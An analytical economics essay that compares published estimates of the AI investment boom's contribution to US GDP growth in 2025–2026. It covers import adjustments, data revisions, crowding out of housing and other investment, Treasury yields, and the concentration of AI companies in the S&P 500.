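| Apollo (investment firm) | Q1–Q3 2026 | AI investment, mainly software and computers | Apparently not | 1.3 of about 2 points, or 65% |
| Chinn on Econbrowser | Q3 2026 | Computers and software | Yes, including all chips | Near zero |

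### The first quarter of 2026, one choice at a time

These estimates are hard to compare directly because they differ in several ways at once. Altering the Federal Reserve calculation for the first quarter of 2026 makes the effect of each choice easier to see.

Before subtracting imports, the contribution is 0.73 plus 0.45, or 1.18 percentage points, which is 56% of the 2.1% growth BEA was reporting when Soto and colleagues wrote. Subtracting imports with their method lowers the share to 35%.

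The 35% estimate subtracts only part of computer imports, to exclude laptops and other household goods. If that part is about 60%, subtracting all computer imports would increase the drag from 0.45 to 0.75 percentage points and reduce AI's contribution to 0.43 points, or 20% of growth. The true share is probably closer to 20% than to 35%, since servers account for most of the recent increase in computer imports.

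Counting all software also raises the estimate, because companies bought more software every year before the AI boom. Software investment is about 2.4% of GDP. If it would have grown 8% a year without AI (a rate chosen for illustration), this ordinary growth contributes

$$0.024 \times 8 \approx 0.19 \text{ points}$$

Counting only the growth above that trend reduces the published 0.73 points to 0.54, or 26% of growth. Also subtracting all computer imports would leave 0.24 points, or 11%.

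Estimates of AI's share also depend on the period they cover. No single published series covers the four quarters to early 2026, but a rough one can be built from Bank of Italy figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 and Federal Reserve figures for the next two. AI's net contributions in those quarters were 0.6, 0.2, 0.14 and 0.73 percentage points, an average of 0.42. Growth averaged 2.7% over the same period on the figures available in June 2026, so AI's share was about 15%. AI's net contribution was unusually large in the first quarter of 2026, so an estimate for that quarter alone makes the economy look more dependent on AI than it was over the full four quarters.

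| Version of the Q1 2026 estimate | Contribution (points) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| No imports subtracted | 1.18 | 56% |
| As published, with part of computer imports subtracted | 0.73 | 35% |
| All computer imports subtracted (assuming a 60% weight) | 0.43 | 20% |
| As published, but only above-trend software | 0.54 | 26% |
| Average over the year to Q1 2026 | 0.42 | 15% |
| As published, but using BEA's September figure for GDP growth | 0.73 | 29% |

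Other calculations give more extreme results for the same quarter. At the upper end, Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed a calculation that software and information technology equipment had contributed 1.34 percentage points of the 2.0% growth, or 67%. That calculation uses an early GDP figure and does not subtract imports. At the lower end, Chinn subtracted imports of semiconductors as well as computers. He judged in Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (August 2026) that AI's direct effect was roughly "a wash" in every recent quarter except the second quarter of 2026.

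Subtracting imported chips is right when an American factory puts them into servers, because the server's price includes the foreign chip. But the import figures include chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, which Chinn's investment categories leave out. His comparison also omits the construction of data centers and power stations, nearly all of which is American work. Both choices lower his result, so "near zero" is better read as a low estimate than as the most likely one.

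ING's 36%, by contrast, seems to subtract too little for imports. Growth in the year to the second quarter was about 2.1% on the data then available, so ING's figures imply that AI contributed 0.93 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.76 after, a difference of less than 0.2 points. Yet Knightley also reports that the monthly trade deficit in computers and chips grew from $20 billion to more than $40 billion over about two years, an average increase of roughly 0.4% of GDP each year.

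Price adjustments account for much of the difference. Knightley adjusts imports for inflation with a producer price index for electronic components, which rose steeply during the chip shortage. The investment figures use BEA's price indexes for computers and software. If component prices rose faster than server prices, the adjustment makes server imports appear to grow more slowly than the investment they went into. The estimate then counts some imported equipment as American-made. Knightley's estimate of a third of growth is therefore probably too high, even for the year he studied.

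### When growth is close to zero

Growth was weak in the last quarter of 2025, partly because government spending and exports fell. Soto and colleagues estimate that the AI categories contributed 0.75 percentage points before imports. Net imports subtracted 0.61 points, leaving 0.14. These contributions are ordinary in size, but their share of growth depends almost entirely on when it is calculated.

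| BEA's figure for Q4 2025 growth | Month published | Share after subtracting imports | Share before subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | February 2026 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.7% | March 2026 | 20% | 107% |
| 0.5% | April 2026 | 28% | 150% |
| 0.2% | September 2026 | 70% | 375% |

Every row uses the same contributions, though in practice BEA's revisions would have changed them slightly too. The March figure comes from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). A journalist writing in February could have said that AI provided 10% of growth, and one writing in October could have said 70%, even though what companies had built was the same.

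The arithmetic is simple. If AI contributes *c* points to growth of *g* percent, its share is *c/g*, and a small revision to growth, Δ*g*, changes the share by approximately

$$-\frac{c}{g^2}\,\Delta g$$

AI's share of growth is its contribution divided by the growth rate, so the same revision to growth changes the share far more in a weak quarter. If AI contributes 0.7 percentage points, cutting the growth estimate from 4% to 3.5% raises its share from about 18% to 20%, while cutting it from 1% to 0.5% raises the share from 70% to 140%.

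AI's share of growth can also be negative. The Canadian investment bank TD Securities estimated that AI had lowered growth in the same quarter by nearly 0.6 points, according to TMGM's *US GDP*. With growth then at 1.4%, AI's share would be about −40%, which has no useful meaning.

TD estimates that investment contributed 0.7 points, close to the 0.75 points estimated by Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. But TD subtracts 1.3 points for imports, more than twice as much as they do. TD counts imported chips as well as computers. It also appears to subtract these imports in full, while Soto and colleagues give them a reduced weight. If that weight was about 60%, using the full weight would raise their import subtraction to roughly one point. Chips and changes in the data between February and July would then account for the remaining 0.3 points or so.

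Even the net figure of 0.14 may be too low, because servers are installed some time after they arrive. The contribution averaged about 0.44 points over the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and this average is a steadier guide than either 0.14 or 0.73.

Data revisions also change both AI's estimated contribution and total growth. In July, Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) used the Federal Reserve staff's method to estimate that AI contributed 0.63 points of the 1.6% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 39%. BEA had by then raised its growth estimate to 2.1%, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of imports. On the newer data, AI's contribution rose to 0.73 points, but its share of growth fell to 35%.

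### Tariffs and the import surge of early 2025

Imports are an especially poor guide to AI's contribution in early 2025. Companies expected President Trump to impose tariffs, so they hurried to import equipment beforehand. Imports of computers, peripherals and parts rose at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. Investment in computers rose at a rate of 104%, less than half as fast.

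The two annualized rates correspond to increases of about 35% and 20% within the quarter. Some of the extra equipment must have gone into warehouses. Estimates that subtract imports from fixed investment alone don't include that equipment until its owners install it.

For the first quarter of 2025, subtracting imports cut the Bank of Italy's estimate of AI's contribution to US growth from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. If computer imports had grown only as fast as computer investment, the reduction would have been a little over half as large, and AI's net contribution would have been at least 0.6 points, twice the published figure.

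The distortion reversed over the next two quarters. Computer imports grew at annual rates of 47% in the second quarter and 24% in the third, while investment in computers grew at 62% and 46%, which is consistent with companies installing equipment they had stockpiled. Over the full nine months, imports rose about 57% and investment about 48%, a much smaller gap than in the first quarter. Nine-month estimates such as Pantheon's 0.3 points are therefore more trustworthy than any of the quarterly figures behind them.

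Companies responded to the tariffs by stockpiling, and Aigazine, a trade publication, argues that they also brought investment forward. That would have raised Furman's figure for the first half of 2025 and lowered the figures for later quarters. The incentive to invest early weakened once Trump exempted AI equipment. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, dates that decision to mid-2025 and reports that AI-related inputs have since entered the country almost entirely tariff-free. The import surges of late 2025 and 2026 are therefore more likely to reflect new data centers than fear of tariffs.

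### Apollo's 65% after the November revision

Apollo published its estimate before BEA revised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3% on November 25, 2026. The "roughly 2%" in its calculation matches total GDP growth over the first three quarters of the year. GDP grew at annual rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and, as first reported, 3.4%, which compound to 2.02% over nine months. With the revised third quarter, the total is 2.24%.

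If AI's contribution had stayed at 1.3 points, its share of growth would have fallen to 58%, but the revision also raised AI-related investment. Rainey put the first estimate of business investment growth at 12.7%. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese news report on the data, gives the revised figure as 16.1%.

Business investment is about 14% of GDP, so the revision added roughly 0.5 points to annualized growth in the quarter, or 0.12 points to growth over the nine months. Not all of that was AI investment. BEA barely changed its figure for equipment, from 20.9% to 21.8%, and the largest upward revision seems to have been to software. The revised components imply that software investment grew at nearly 20%, about twice the 9.6% first reported. Adding only the extra software raises Apollo's estimate of AI's contribution to about 1.36 points and its share of growth to 61%.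 Adding the whole revision would raise them to 1.42 points and 63%.

Apollo's headline share therefore holds up fairly well after the revision, at around 60%. It has two larger weaknesses. First, a contribution this large is plausible only if imports are not subtracted, and Chinn found that BEA had revised AI-related imports up along with the investment. Second, the 1.3 points are easy to misread because they are cumulative over nine months, whereas nearly every other estimate uses annual rates. At an annual rate, Apollo's figure is about 1.7 points. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) gives the number without a period, so a reader could easily compare it with the Federal Reserve's 0.73 and conclude that AI's contribution had not quite doubled.

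### Choosing among the estimates

Estimates that ignore imports, including those from Furman, the St. Louis Fed and Apollo, measure how much AI-related spending has added to demand. They are useful for assessing demand for suppliers' goods worldwide, or how much of the growth in American business investment depends on one industry. TD's figure of 87% of fixed investment growth in 2025 is one such estimate. None of them measures how much of the growth in US production came from AI.

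The import-adjusted estimates are better for that purpose. Those covering nine months or more of 2025 are fairly close to each other, at about 0.2 to 0.4 points, apart from Goldman's estimate of zero. But they rely on official statistics that have gaps. The Goldman estimates reported by Fortune imply that these statistics have understated AI's contribution by about 0.2 points a year since 2022. If the same was true in 2025, the full contribution was about 0.4 to 0.6 points.

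Another approach is to add up the output of technology industries instead of spending. Carpinelli and colleagues did this for the first half of 2025 and found that these industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth. This method counts sales of AI services as well as data center construction. But the 40% is for the whole technology sector, and AI's share of it is unknown. More than half of the second-quarter figure came from computer systems design, which includes a lot of ordinary programming and consulting.

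These estimates are all accounting exercises and do not measure how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Companies might have spent the money on something else, and the construction workers might have built houses instead.

Several of the estimates come from firms with money at stake. EconoTimes reported that Apollo and Goldman Sachs together arranged about $44 billion of notes in November 2026 to finance AI chips for SpaceX. Both firms gain if investors remain willing to lend for data centers, yet Apollo's estimate is among the highest and Goldman's is the lowest. Their interests are a reason to check the method behind each estimate, but not enough to tell whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

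## What US growth might have been without the AI boom

Furman calculated that, after subtracting AI's contribution, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025. This measures how fast the rest of the economy grew during the boom. The rest of the economy would have been different without the boom, so the figure doesn't show that the US would have stagnated without AI, as many readers concluded. Savers would have lent their money to other borrowers, and the Fed would probably have set lower interest rates. On the other hand, businesses that sell to the electricians who wire data centers would have had fewer customers.

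If AI-related investment contributes *c* percentage points to growth after subtracting imports, its full effect is roughly

$$c \times (1 + k - d)$$

Here *k* is the other US production that each dollar of AI-related production generates, and *d* is the other US production it displaces. Simple subtraction is correct only if *k* equals *d*.

Economists call the displacement "crowding out" and usually apply the term to government borrowing. Krugman (2026) applies it to data centers in *AI Versus Everything Else*. Near full employment, a company that wants more workers and funds has to outbid someone else for them. In a slump, many workers are idle, so new spending displaces little and may even encourage other companies to invest, which Krugman calls "crowding in".

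The US economy has shown signs of both weakness and a shortage of capacity. Wells reports that employers added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, which suggests a weak economy, although deportations also reduced the number of available workers. Brown reported that inflation excluding food and energy had reached 3.3% by October 2026, a sign that the economy was short of capacity. The clearest shortages are in the things data centers need. Labor was probably not scarce everywhere, since Baker calculates that total wages rose only 4.2% over the year to the third quarter, or 0.6% after inflation.

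### Interest rates and housing

Higher interest rates deter some investors much more than others. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly its price times the interest rate plus the rate at which it loses value:

$$\text{cost} \approx P \times (r + \delta)$$

A rise in interest rates increases the yearly cost of a house by a larger percentage than that of a server, because a server loses value faster. If the rate rises from 6% to 7.3%, a house that wears out at 2% a year costs 9.3% of its price per year instead of 8%, an increase of about 16%. A server that loses a quarter of its value each year costs 32.3% instead of 31%, an increase of about 4%. AI companies also expect very high returns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Ma (2026), *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*, said of their borrowing, "They don't really care what they're paying." They may start to care as they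 rely more on debt, because lenders now charge some of them a noticeable risk premium, according to Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*.

Mortgage rates did rise by about that much in 2026, from about 6% before the Iran war to almost 7.3% in early October. Krugman (2026) estimates in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* that this adds $431 a month to the cost of a $500,000 mortgage. According to Baker, home building fell in six of the seven quarters through the third quarter of 2026. Builders started homes at an annual rate of 1.22 million in September, 5.2% lower than in August, according to NAHB's *Single-Family Starts Down as Affordability Challenges Persist* (2026).

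The table compares construction with the equipment categories that include AI servers. The late-2025 figure for computers is from Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted in Edwards's *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (2026). The figures for the third quarter of 2026 are from Rainey, and the rest are from BEA (2026). All are annualized and adjusted for inflation, and all predate BEA's latest revisions.

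| Quarter | Equipment | Housing | Business structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Computers and communication equipment, +61% | −1.7% | −6.5% |
| Q1 2026 | All business equipment, +17.2% | −8.0% | −6.7% |
| Q3 2026 | Computers and related equipment, +37.4% | −3.3% | – |

Business structures include data centers, so the rest of the category did worse than the overall figures. Baker reports that it has been shrinking since the start of 2025.

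Moving a dollar of spending from houses to servers lowers GDP, because American workers build the house and foreign factories make most of the server. In the earlier example of a $4.5 million data center with an imported rack, only $1.5 million of the spending added to GDP. If financing that data center raised interest rates enough to prevent $1.5 million of home building, GDP would not rise.

However, the housing slump began when AI-related investment was still fairly small, so AI did not start it. Ma reports that housing investment peaked in early 2021 and that the market has been largely frozen since 2022, when the Fed began raising interest rates steeply to fight inflation. Office construction had also been weak since the pandemic, and factory construction was falling from a peak that federal subsidies had helped create.

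Higher mortgage rates could also have done only limited damage to growth. *Residential Investment Nowcasted Down* (Chinn, 2026) cites an Atlanta Fed estimate that housing investment was falling at a 7.9% rate in the fourth quarter of 2026, subtracting 0.29 points from GDP growth. At the same ratio, the third-quarter fall would have subtracted about 0.12 points. If AI caused half of each decline, its effect on housing reduced GDP growth by about 0.06 points in the third quarter and 0.15 in the fourth.

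### How much of the rise in Treasury yields AI explains

Mortgage rates follow the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, which is the interest rate the US government pays to borrow for ten years. That yield was about 4.3% in early 2026 and 4.5% in early summer. It passed 5.3% in mid-October before dropping to 5.1% within days, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). Krugman thinks the AI industry's demand for funds is probably the biggest cause of the rise, with the Iran war as a trigger. Baker calls this the generally accepted view, though he has doubts about it.

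In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) blames the federal budget deficit for higher yields. He looked at which parts of the economy save and which borrow. Around 2000, American companies outside finance invested so heavily that together they became net borrowers. In the AI boom, they were still net savers through the first quarter of 2026, while the government borrowed on a huge scale.

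This comparison is not decisive, because companies can push interest rates up by saving less than before, even if they never become net borrowers. The data also end before much of the borrowing took place. Ma reports that the ratings firm S&P Global expects the combined cash flow of the six biggest AI spenders to be negative in both 2026 and 2027.

*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) uses the sharp fall in AI shares in early November as another test of whether AI borrowing had raised yields. If it had, Brooks reasoned, yields should have fallen as investors began to expect tighter rules on data centers. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the ten-year yield that markets expected ten years ahead did not. He concluded that deficits had raised yields.

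But that forward yield covers roughly 2036 to 2046. A construction boom that S&P expects to level off in 2028 should mostly affect rates before 2036, including the ten-year yield that matters for mortgages. One of Brooks's readers also objected that a fall in AI share prices does not mean AI companies will borrow less.

Share prices and yields also fell together in October, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). That is weak evidence for the opposite view, because frightened investors buy Treasury bonds in almost any sell-off, which lowers yields.

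In a poll of finance experts by the Clark Center, a research center at the University of Chicago, about 80%, weighted by confidence, said that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to higher yields across advanced economies. Many added that there were other causes, and neither of the poll's two questions was about AI.

The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models that split the ten-year yield into the short-term rates investors expect and the extra return they want for holding a long bond. Expected short-term rates explained much of the yield's rise in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). This counts against the idea that heavy bond issuance by the government or AI companies caused most of the rise by itself. AI may still have contributed, since investors may expect the Fed to keep rates high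 partly because AI spending is adding to demand and inflation. The economist Neil Dutta argued to Fortune (2025) that AI investment also keeps interest rates up by lifting share prices.

The only precise estimate comes from Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs, who calculated in August 2026 that AI companies' borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points. This had reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, or about 0.03% of GDP, as reported in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). They wrote before yields surged in September, so AI's part in the roughly one-point rise over the past year could be anything from a few hundredths of a point to more than half a point. Krugman's view is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it to be right.

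### Construction workers, chips and electricity

Data centers can displace other projects even if interest rates don't change. Rindels and Mericle found that gross margins on data center construction were more than twice those on projects outside technology, so builders have good reason to move their crews to data centers. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers, and thinks this competition for workers now matters more than interest rates. He adds that deportations have made the shortage worse.

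Chips are scarce too. Baker notes that computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades before the AI boom. Wells reports that consumer prices for memory chips had recently risen by more than 170% in a year. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said that in the race between supply and demand, "so far, demand is winning" (Sen, 2026, *Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom*). Economists at the New York Fed (2026) found that the costs were already reaching buyers of consumer electronics.

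The shortage hurts those buyers more than it hurts GDP. Laptops are usually imported, so when a family decides not to buy one, consumer spending and imports fall together. The shortage lowers GDP when it holds back US production of goods such as cars, which need the same kinds of chips.

Electricity shortages are mostly local, because moving power over long distances requires transmission lines that take years to build. Data centers used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to Wells. Households with higher bills have less to spend on other things, and a factory may go elsewhere if it can't get a grid connection. There is no good national estimate of the lost output.

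Some AI spending displaces other spending within the technology industry. Rindels and Mericle point out that companies facing large new bills for AI services may cut spending on other software, a shift that has little effect on total GDP.

### Spending that AI sets off

Construction workers and American suppliers spend part of what data centers pay them, and that spending becomes someone else's income. If people spend a fraction *s* of each extra dollar on American products, the total increase in production per dollar of the original work is

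$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

This total is called the multiplier. After taxes, saving and imports, *s* might be about a third, which gives a multiplier of 1.5. In the earlier example, the $1.5 million of American work on the data center would then raise US production by $2.25 million. The $3 million paid for the rack mostly leads to further spending in Mexico and Asia.

A multiplier of 1.5 requires idle workers. If every restaurant near the site is already full and short of staff, the electricians' spending raises prices or displaces other diners. The Fed may also raise interest rates to restrain the extra demand, so the additional output beyond the original spending can shrink to almost nothing.

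The boom could spread further if companies that expect to gain from AI invest more in their own businesses. In the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), Aakash Kalyani of the St. Louis Fed and Huiyu Li of the San Francisco Fed looked for evidence of this in public companies' quarterly calls with investors.

Kalyani and Li found every sentence in a call that mentioned AI or a related term, such as "machine learning". They counted the positive words in those sentences, subtracted the number of negative ones and divided by the number of sentences in the whole call. A company counted as AI-positive in a quarter if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for 2012 to 2025. They then compared these companies' investment with other companies', using accounts filed with regulators. Public companies make about 60% of US business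 investment.

Almost a quarter of public companies were AI-positive by the third quarter of 2025, up from nearly none in 2016. Their investment grew about 25 percentage points faster than other companies' in the first three quarters of 2025. Since early 2024, AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in public companies' capital spending, while other companies' investment has fallen slightly.

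But the largest 1% of companies, mostly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, supplied 10 of the 11 percentage points of growth in capital spending by AI-positive companies in 2025. Many of the other AI-positive companies did not increase investment significantly. This is evidence against the idea that optimism about AI caused a general surge in investment, though Kalyani and Li note that smaller companies' demand for AI services encourages the largest companies to build.

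The method can't show that optimism causes investment, because a company that is building data centers will naturally talk about AI with enthusiasm. The slight decline elsewhere could be due to crowding out, but it could also be due to tariffs or high interest rates.

### Money from abroad

A country can invest more without cutting other spending if foreigners finance the extra investment. In the technology boom of the 1990s, unlike in the AI boom, other investment rose as a share of GDP alongside technology investment. Krugman attributes most of this difference to the foreign money that flowed into the US then, and sees no similar surge now.

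In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Federal Reserve Board economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) studied how earlier technology booms affected the current account, which is mainly the trade balance plus income from investments abroad. A country with a current account deficit is drawing on foreigners' savings. The economists used quarterly US data from 1993 to 2019 and a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables, plus assumptions that separate one cause from another.

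Their variables were output, labor productivity, import prices, the current account and the price of capital goods relative to consumer goods. They assumed that only shocks to progress built into new equipment, such as better chips, can permanently change that relative price. Companies must buy the equipment to benefit from this progress. A separate shock, to progress that raises productivity generally, had little effect on the current account.

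After a typical equipment shock (one standard deviation), investment rises by about 2% over the first year and output gradually rises by about half a percentage point. The current account deficit widens by about 0.2% of GDP for several quarters, then slowly shrinks back. Import prices rise by about one percentage point in the first year.

Private investment is about 18% of GDP, so a 2% increase equals about 0.36% of GDP. If the deficit widened by 0.2% of GDP, that would finance roughly 55% of the increase, and Americans would have to finance the rest by saving more or cutting other investment.

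The present boom could differ from earlier ones in size and in kind. Fiori and colleagues identify past shocks by a lasting fall in the relative price of equipment, but they acknowledge that computer prices are now rising. They also expect the trade deficit to last longer this time, because about 90% of high-tech equipment comes from abroad and companies plan to keep increasing their spending. Foreign money is financing part of the boom. Baker reports that the inflation-adjusted trade deficit reached an annual rate of $1,320 billion in the third quarter of 2026, close to the record set when companies stockpiled goods before the 2025 tariffs. Krugman therefore draws too sharp a contrast with the 1990s.

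### Would business investment have shrunk?

Pantheon's Oliver Allen made a strong version of the claim that business investment would have fallen without AI in the last quarter of 2025. Total business investment rose at a 2.6% rate, but investment in equipment other than computers and communication gear "plunged by 17%", as Edwards reported. That is an annualized rate, equivalent to a fall of about 4.5% within the quarter.

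Subtracting AI-related categories does leave a decline in that quarter. Over longer periods, the rest of business investment looks flat or slightly lower. Baker says real spending on other equipment has "barely risen" in two years, and Kalyani and Li found a slight decline at companies that were not AI-positive. Investment in structures was weakest, falling 5.3% in 2025 according to early figures from DBnomics.

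Business investment would almost certainly have grown much more slowly without AI, but the evidence can't show that it would have shrunk, because it doesn't show what companies would have done without the boom. Builders would have had more workers for warehouses and factories, chips would have been cheaper, and Amazon and Microsoft would still have invested in something. Investment outside AI fell only slightly, so the decline could be explained even if AI had crowded out only a modest amount of other investment.

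### A range for growth without AI

The fall in construction puts a rough upper limit on how much other activity AI investment crowded out. Housing, business structures and public works together subtracted 0.35, 0.45, 0.28 and 0.54 points from annualized GDP growth in the four quarters to early 2026, according to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026). The average is 0.41 points, almost the same as AI's average net contribution of 0.42 points over those quarters. If AI caused the entire fall in construction and displaced nothing else, its effect on growth was about zero.

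The table applies different assumptions to the same four quarters, when growth averaged 2.7% according to figures available in June 2026. It leaves out any extra spending by people whose shares have risen.

| Economy | Assumption | AI's effect on growth (points) | Growth without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near full capacity | AI caused all of the fall in construction | 0.0 | 2.7% |
| Near full capacity | AI caused a quarter of the fall | 0.3 | 2.4% |
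| Either | AI displaced nothing and set off nothing | 0.4 | 2.3% |
| Weak | AI displaced nothing, and the multiplier was 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1% |

The zero in the top row is very unlikely, because housing and office building were weak before AI spending took off. The effect could be below zero if the boom also held back a lot of investment in American-made equipment, but Rindels and Mericle estimate only $10 billion in lost investment, which is far too little. The bottom row fits 2025 best because employers were hiring few people, although builders in the busiest data center regions had little spare capacity. In late 2026, mortgage rates were above 7% for part of the fall and computer prices were climbing, so a larger share of AI's measured contribution probably displaced other American production.

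## How a few AI firms came to weigh so much in share indexes

AI accounts for about a third or less of recent US growth, on most estimates that subtract imports. But companies linked to AI supplied more than three-quarters of the rise in the S&P 500 between late 2022 and the end of 2025, on a generous definition of "linked". GDP counts only current US production, whereas share prices reflect the profits investors expect companies to earn worldwide over many years.

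### How one company moves an index

In a capitalization-weighted index, a company's contribution to the index's return is

$$\text{contribution} = w \times r$$

Here *w* is the company's share of the index's value at the start of the period, and *r* is its return. If a company with an 8% weight returns 40%, it adds 3.2 percentage points to the index's return. In an equal-weighted index of 500 companies, the same company has a weight of 0.2% and adds 0.08 points.

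A company that beats the index also gains weight in it. If the index as a whole returns *R*, the new weight is

$$w' = w \times \frac{1+r}{1+R}$$

If a company makes up 8% of an index and its shares rise 40% while the index rises 10%, its weight grows to 10.2%. If its shares then fall 40%, the fall takes 4.1 percentage points off the index, more than the 3.2 points the rise added.

RBC Wealth Management's *Setting The Stage For 2026* reports that seven companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, made up 25% of the S&P 500's value in 2025 and supplied 52% of its return. The index gained about 18% that year, so the seven must have returned roughly 37% and the other companies about 11.5%. An equal-weighted version of the index would give the seven a combined weight of 1.4%, so its return was probably much closer to 11.5% than to 18%.

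Shares in large companies don't always outperform. From 2003 through 2022, the equal-weighted version of the S&P 500 beat the ordinary one by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year, according to RBC Wealth Management's *The ‘Great Narrowing’*. The ordinary index then took the lead, and CaixaBank Research notes that 2025 was the third year in a row in which seven big technology companies, the "Magnificent 7", outperformed the rest of the index.

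The lead switched between the ordinary and equal-weighted indexes in 2026. Early in the year, the equal-weighted index was setting records while the ordinary one was not, according to Yardeni QuickTakes. AI shares then surged in April and May. From June 2 to late July, the ordinary index fell 2.6% while the equal-weighted one rose 3.2%, according to HB Wealth's *US Stocks Remain Captive to Continuously Evolving AI Theme*. The average AI company in the index lost 14.4%, and the average non-AI company gained 5.0%. Those averages imply that only about 9% of the companies, or 46, counted as AI companies. Their losses pulled the ordinary index down while most shares were rising.

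The biggest AI companies were no longer the best performers. S&P Global (2026) tracks 58 companies with AI revenue and found that only three of the ten largest earners did much better than the S&P 500 from January to July. Among the smaller ones, 56% beat it. These figures predate autumn's steep fall in AI shares.

### The ten largest companies

The ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the S&P 500 in early September 2026, up from 17% in 2015 (Carlson, 2026, *It's a Concentrated World*). Each was worth at least $1 trillion. Other 2026 counts are slightly higher, at 41% in May (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*) and a record 43% in July (Greenberg, 2026, *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*). Market moves explain some of the difference. Analysts may also differ on whether Alphabet, which has two share classes in the index, takes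 up one of the ten places or two.

The figure was about 19% in 1990 and 23% at the end of 2000, according to RBC Wealth Management's *The Narrowing Of Focus* (2026). It was probably higher at the dot-com peak in March 2000, which year-end figures miss, but still far below today's level. Edwards and Didio of S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, had to go back to the mid-1960s to find an earlier match (*In the Shadows of Giants*).

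The ten largest companies also have more in common than they used to. In 1990 they included IBM, Exxon, General Electric and the cigarette maker Philip Morris, so bad news for one industry left most of them unharmed. Morningstar (2026) reported that the chipmakers Broadcom and Micron had joined the top ten of the US market by the end of May 2026. Both sell to the data center builders that were already in the top ten.

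When the largest companies do best, they raise both the index and their own weight in it. This nearly guarantees the pattern that Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of Morgan Stanley found, in which the S&P 500 had above-average returns in periods when concentration was rising. Carlson takes some comfort from their research, but the pattern describes how markets become concentrated and doesn't help predict what a concentrated market will do next.

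### The claim that AI supplied three-quarters of the gains

Journalists and politicians often say that AI companies have produced 75% of the stock market's gains since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The fact-checking site EconoFact traced the claim to *The Blob*, a September 2025 report by Michael Cembalest, chief strategist of J.P. Morgan's asset and wealth management arm. According to Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch*, the report credited AI-related shares with 75% of the S&P 500's returns, 80% of its earnings growth and 90% of its growth in capital spending.

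A few months later, Cembalest (2026) updated the numbers in *Smothering Heights* and named the 42 companies: 28 "direct AI" companies, eight electric utilities and six makers or installers of equipment such as cooling systems. Their share prices had risen 190% by late December 2025, while the rest of the index had risen 26%. The 42 companies accounted for 78% of the index's price gain, 66% of its earnings growth and 71% of its growth in capital spending and research.

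These figures are consistent. To supply 78% of the gain, the 42 companies must have started with about a third of the index's value. A 190% rise in that third would add a little over 60 points to the index, out of a total gain of about 80. The companies would then have ended with about 53% of the index, which fits Cembalest's statement that the 28 direct AI companies alone made up half of it.

The weak point is the list of companies, which includes Tesla, Uber, Adobe, the printer maker HP, and Apple, which earns most of its money from phones. The calculation attributes all of these companies' gains to AI. ChatGPT also came out near the bottom of a slump in technology shares, so part of the gain was a recovery that might have happened anyway. The calculation shows that companies now involved in AI supplied three-quarters of the gains, but not that AI itself did.

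The nearest equivalent figure for 2026 comes from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported by the financial news site Parameter (2026). Jefferies found that AI shares had produced over 80% of the S&P 500's return for the year up to about May, and that the index without them had risen just 2%. That was close to the top of the spring surge, and the percentage would have been very different by late July. A narrower list of companies also gives a lower figure. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* cites an estimate that 48 companies benefiting from AI spending, in industries such as chips, metals and power, had supplied 42% of recent market returns.

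### How much of the rise came from profits

A share's price equals the company's earnings per share multiplied by its price-earnings (P/E) ratio, the number of dollars investors pay for each dollar of annual earnings. Price changes therefore split into two parts:

$$1 + \text{price change} = (1 + \text{earnings growth}) \times (1 + \text{change in P/E})$$

Dividing one column of Cembalest's data by the other gives the change in the ratio.

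| November 2022 to December 2025 | Share prices | Earnings | Implied change in P/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 AI-related companies | +190% | +153% | +15% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | +26% | +19% | +6% |
| Europe | +33% | +4% | +28% |
| Japan | +59% | +52% | +5% |
| China | +50% | +15% | +30% |

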